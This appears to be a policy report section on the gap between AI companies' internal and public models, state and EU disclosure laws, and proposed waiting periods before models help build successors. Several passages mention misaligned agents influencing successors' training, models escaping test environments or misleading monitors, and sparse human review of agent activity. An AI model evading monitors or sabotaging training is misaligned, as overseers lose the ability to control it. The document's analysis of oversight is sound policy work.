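Competition is probably the strongest reason to release, but a company that leads its rivals can still hold some progress back. If its best internal model is four months ahead of anything they can build, it can sell a model slightly better than theirs and keep most of that lead internal, because customers have no better option. If its rivals are only one month behind, it can hold back only about a month of progress before it starts to lose customers.

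The lag at the leading company can therefore grow to roughly the size of its lead over rivals, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. For the lag to become much longer, one company would have to pull ahead, or all of them would have to delay releases at once. A joint delay would be hard to sustain without a rule, because any company could win customers by releasing first. One company pulling ahead, the possibility that Buck and Anders raised, is more plausible, but some of the researchers doubted that its lead would last, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other companies make the same discoveries.

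Seven researchers expected governments to stop companies from keeping research-capable models to themselves. In 2026, US government restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 mostly had the opposite effect, because they delayed customers' access while many of the companies' staff could still use the models.

### What would tell the two views apart?

The most useful evidence would be the dates on which each company gave its best models to most employees and to customers. METR has already collected the employee dates at Anthropic. The gap between the two dates was 105 days for the first Mythos-class model. If it rises to six or nine months for later models, Patel's prediction will look right. If it stays at three or four months or falls, the financial and competitive pressures are probably still limiting it.

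A longer interval wouldn't necessarily mean that companies prefer secrecy. Anthropic's November pause to improve its classifiers, for example, could lengthen the lag but has little to do with keeping a research advantage. A company worried about misuse should release the model once the safeguards are ready, while one protecting its lead would find another reason to wait. Whether the company restricted its own use during the delay, as OpenAI did with Astra, would also help distinguish the motives.

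Outsiders can also watch how companies respond to each other's releases. Suppose a rival releases a model that beats a company's public one, and the company has a better model it hasn't released. If it releases that model within weeks, it still cares about losing customers. If it holds the model back for months while customers leave for the rival, it presumably values its internal research more than keeping them.

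How a company divides its computing power would show a change of priorities earlier than its release dates would. If a company gave a growing share of its chips to internal agents while customers were still waiting for capacity, it would be choosing research over sales. An evaluator with METR's level of access could check this.

Another early sign could be internal models that keep improving at research while falling behind public ones at writing, slides or customer service. A developer that plans to sell a model has to make it good at ordinary work, so this pattern would mean the company has probably stopped preparing its internal models for sale. The capability gap would then grow in research and shrink or reverse in the work most customers do.

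## What must companies disclose about internal models, and what limits are proposed?

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The reports are confidential and don't cover how far these models are ahead of public ones. It is unclear whether EU law covers purely internal models. Researchers have proposed fuller disclosure, and in late 2026 Dario Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel each proposed limiting how companies use their newest models.

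### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a general framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test data, according to Kwon and Casper. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days.

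One trigger in SB 53 is a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define "extensively". Fifty researchers using a new model to design its successor may be a tiny share of the staff, but their use could matter more than that of thousands of colleagues who use the model to write emails.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to send similar quarterly summaries to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. They must also register, so New York will know which companies to ask, but they do not have to list their internal models. Kwon and Casper found that RAISE lacked SB 53's protections for whistleblowers.

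In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies can sign a code of practice on how to meet them. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report when they put a model on the market. In a passage quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the code requires the report to describe the model's use in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office may therefore learn how staff used a model, but only when the model goes on sale. Anthropic might never have to write such a report for Model 2, which it has no plans to sell.

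| Law | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | The general framework, but not the summaries |
| RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk from internal use | New York's Department of Financial Services | The general framework, but not the summaries |
| EU AI Act and code | Putting a model on the market; internal use is disputed | The EU's AI Office | Not the full Model Report |

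The United States has no federal equivalent. Early government access under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand a model's code, training data and weights. But Kwon and Casper found that the bill's penalties would apply only once a company released the model to outsiders.

A federal law could reduce disclosure if it overrode the state laws without replacing their duties on internal use. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

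### Where does research end and deployment begin?

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service, which can include systems for its own use. It can also apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. But it exempts models and systems built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service.

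For example, a company that uses an internal model only to write training code and run experiments could argue that this is pure research. A regulator could reply that the experiments exist to produce the next commercial product, and that a model doing thousands of hours of useful work is already in service. If the legal department also uses the model to draft contracts, research is no longer its sole purpose. The Act might therefore cover drafting contracts more clearly than speeding up AI development, which is the more worrying use. Kwon and Casper read the research exemption as narrow, which would bring more internal models under the Act.

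Reports may also reach regulators late. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff received it, so a quarterly summary could easily have reached California after the announcement. Neither state law specifies which changes to a model require an update between reports. The EU code requires companies to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but companies decide which changes are material.

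Regulators also have no independent way to learn what a company has left out of its disclosures. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before testing a drug. AI law is mostly modeled on ordinary product regulation, which assumes the danger starts when a product reaches customers.

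### What would the disclosure proposals reveal?

Charnock and colleagues come closest to asking developers to disclose the size of the gap between internal and public models. They want developers to explain how the models differ in important skills, such as hacking, and whether they belong to the same model family. Developers would also report internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Outsiders could then run the same benchmarks on public models and calculate the gap.

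The list does not include the date when staff first received each model, so the calendar lag could not be calculated. A company could add that date without revealing anything about how it trained the model. The benchmarks might also become too easy to show how much better the best models are.

The list also includes the share of a company's internal AI use that runs on internal models. Outsiders now have to rely on leaks for similar figures. A leaked investor letter estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, according to a passage by Patel quoted in AdamYedidia (2026), *Dwarkesh on public model release*. It also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These figures suggest internal work is becoming more important to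 Anthropic but do not show how good the models are.

In their 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues proposed that companies write a system card before deploying a model internally, and disclose the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures to cleared staff and government agencies. A government could use these cards to work out how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public releases, but the public could not. The primer also recommends tests to detect models that secretly pursue their own goals, rules on which employees can use a model, a board to oversee internal use, and emergency plans made jointly with governments. In return for information, governments could offer companies energy or help with security.

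Apollo Research turned to a different measure in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of their AI research companies hand over to AI agents. It divides the work into carrying out research, reviewing what agents do, and making decisions such as whether to start a training run or release a model. Under the proposal, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would set up a task force to write a common reporting standard. Companies would then report to the government, publish the information in safety reports, or do both.

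A common standard is needed because companies now choose their own measures. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reports 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. A reader cannot tell from these numbers which company has automated more.

People see very little of the agents' activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those. That puts the total at 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people review no more than one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could influence its successors' training without anyone noticing.

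Their standard would mainly reveal risk, rather than the size of the current gap. Two companies could delegate the same share of research to agents even if one used a model customers already had and the other used a much better secret one. But a sharp rise in the share of research that AI leads would be an early sign that research was about to speed up and that the gap might widen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) proposes disclosing similar figures, along with the pace of improvements in training efficiency. It also suggests that governments consider requiring independent tests before internal deployment, which would produce better evidence of a model's ability than a company's own summary.

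### The costs of disclosure

A company could lose trade secrets by reporting too much. Details about a model's family could reveal a new pre-training run to competitors well before release, and details about how the company uses the model could reveal which research tasks are worth automating. A description of the company's monitoring could help attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid it.

Charnock and colleagues think most of these problems are manageable. Companies could publish short summaries, delay the sensitive parts, and give the rest to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview while the model was still restricted, so at least one company found such disclosure acceptable. But confidential reporting requires the public to trust whoever reads the full version, as with the redactions in METR's study of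 Anthropic.

Disclosure could also intensify the race between companies, since a developer that learns it is behind may spend more on its own research or cut safety work. But secrecy doesn't reliably prevent this, because companies also react to rumours. OpenAI began its costly work on the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing one, and an exaggerated rumour could provoke a stronger reaction than an accurate score. The risk seems greatest when a company discloses a large shift of computing power to research, because competitors could respond before the new model exists.

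### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators (outsiders with access similar to an employee's), a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader control over the pace of AI. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it and when they deployed it internally. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block internal use as well as commercial release.

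For the first 60 to 90 days, the speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could later make this waiting period much longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier and covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so staff can still use the new model for other work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the period.

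The rule restricts what staff can do with a model but doesn't give customers access any sooner. It could still reduce the advantage of keeping a model internal. If a company needs one to three months to prepare a new model for release, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers from using the model to build a successor until about the time customers got it.

The projected effect on AI progress is modest. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges, for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly better models, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Model 2, which was only slightly more capable than Mythos 5, might not have triggered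 it.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude are needed to reach a critical level. Six waits would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock get a smaller number because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate and Lifland's both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

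### Patel's public-release rule

Patel would add a condition to Amodei's proposal. A company could not use a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research.

For the first Mythos-class model, the table assumes that Amodei's waiting period would have started on 24 February, when staff received an early version. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days start more than three months later, on 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale.

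| Rule | First day Anthropic could have used the model to build a successor |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 days | 25 April |
| Amodei's 90 days | 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | 7 September |

If the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline had not counted, Patel's date would have been 26 September, by which time Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1. The rule would therefore have slowed Anthropic much more than a simple waiting period would have, and removed most of the research advantage of having the model early.

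Patel expects public use to help researchers find alignment problems, alert governments to what AI can do, and keep power from concentrating in one company. The rule would both limit the gap and reveal it, because outsiders could test every model a company was using to build the next one.

### Is a model unsafe for the public also unsafe for building its successor?

Patel responds to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than anything customers do with it. He says that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch it corrupting the next model's training data.

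This is convincing when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that escapes from its test environment or misleads its monitors is poorly suited to run experiments on its successor.

Patel's argument is weaker for misuse. If a model faithfully did whatever its users asked, a public release would give it to millions of strangers, including some who wanted to build weapons, and one successful jailbreak could be enough. Giving it to a few hundred vetted researchers would be much less dangerous, though one of them could still misuse it. A company could therefore reasonably let its own staff use a model before it had safeguards strong enough for the public, but the argument rules this out.

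AdamYedidia finds Patel's case largely persuasive but doubts that a trouble-free public release would show that a model is safe for AI research. The problem is worse if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, as Patel's exception allows, because customers then never see how the model behaves in the work that worries him most. Ninety days of writing and coding for customers could reveal general dishonesty, but might not reveal a tendency to sabotage training runs.

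Theft is a smaller objection to public release, because customers of a closed model do not receive its weights and thieves can already target an internal model. But a release puts copies on more servers, including cloud partners' servers, which gives attackers more places to try. A thief could also start using a stolen model for research immediately, while its developer was still in the waiting period.

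Imitation is harder to prevent. Rivals could distil a public model by training their own models on its outputs. Even if it refused to discuss AI research, its ordinary coding and reasoning examples would be useful. Patel might welcome some distillation among companies that follow the same rule, because it would make lasting control by one company harder. But a foreign developer outside the rule could also distil the model and use its own copy during the 90 days. Classifiers that detect distillation would slow such developers but probably not stop them.

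Patel's rule might also lead companies to launch models too soon, because each week spent on safeguards would delay their research by a week. Under the rule, Anthropic's November pause in general releases would also have delayed its use of the unreleased models to build successors. Supporters could see this as an advantage, but it would make a company more reluctant to pause.

### Who could enforce the limits?

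A regulator would first have to decide when a model is finished, because a waiting period that begins when training ends could leave out weeks in which staff used earlier snapshots. The regulator would also have to separate research that makes models more capable from safety research, although the same experiment can serve both. For Patel's rule, it would have to decide how closely the public version must match the internal one, because a company could otherwise release a much weaker student model and claim to have complied.

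Checking all this would require access to training records and logs of how staff and agents use each model, which embedded evaluators could have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face because it happened much earlier in development. In November, Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI limited their access but agreed to let them explain the limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

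The pilot is meant to detect attempts by models to undermine human control, so it won't necessarily show the public how far OpenAI's internal models are ahead of its releases. With the same kind of access, an evaluator could confirm when staff received a model and whether they used it to build a successor before a waiting period ended. But a company could refuse that access unless a law required it.
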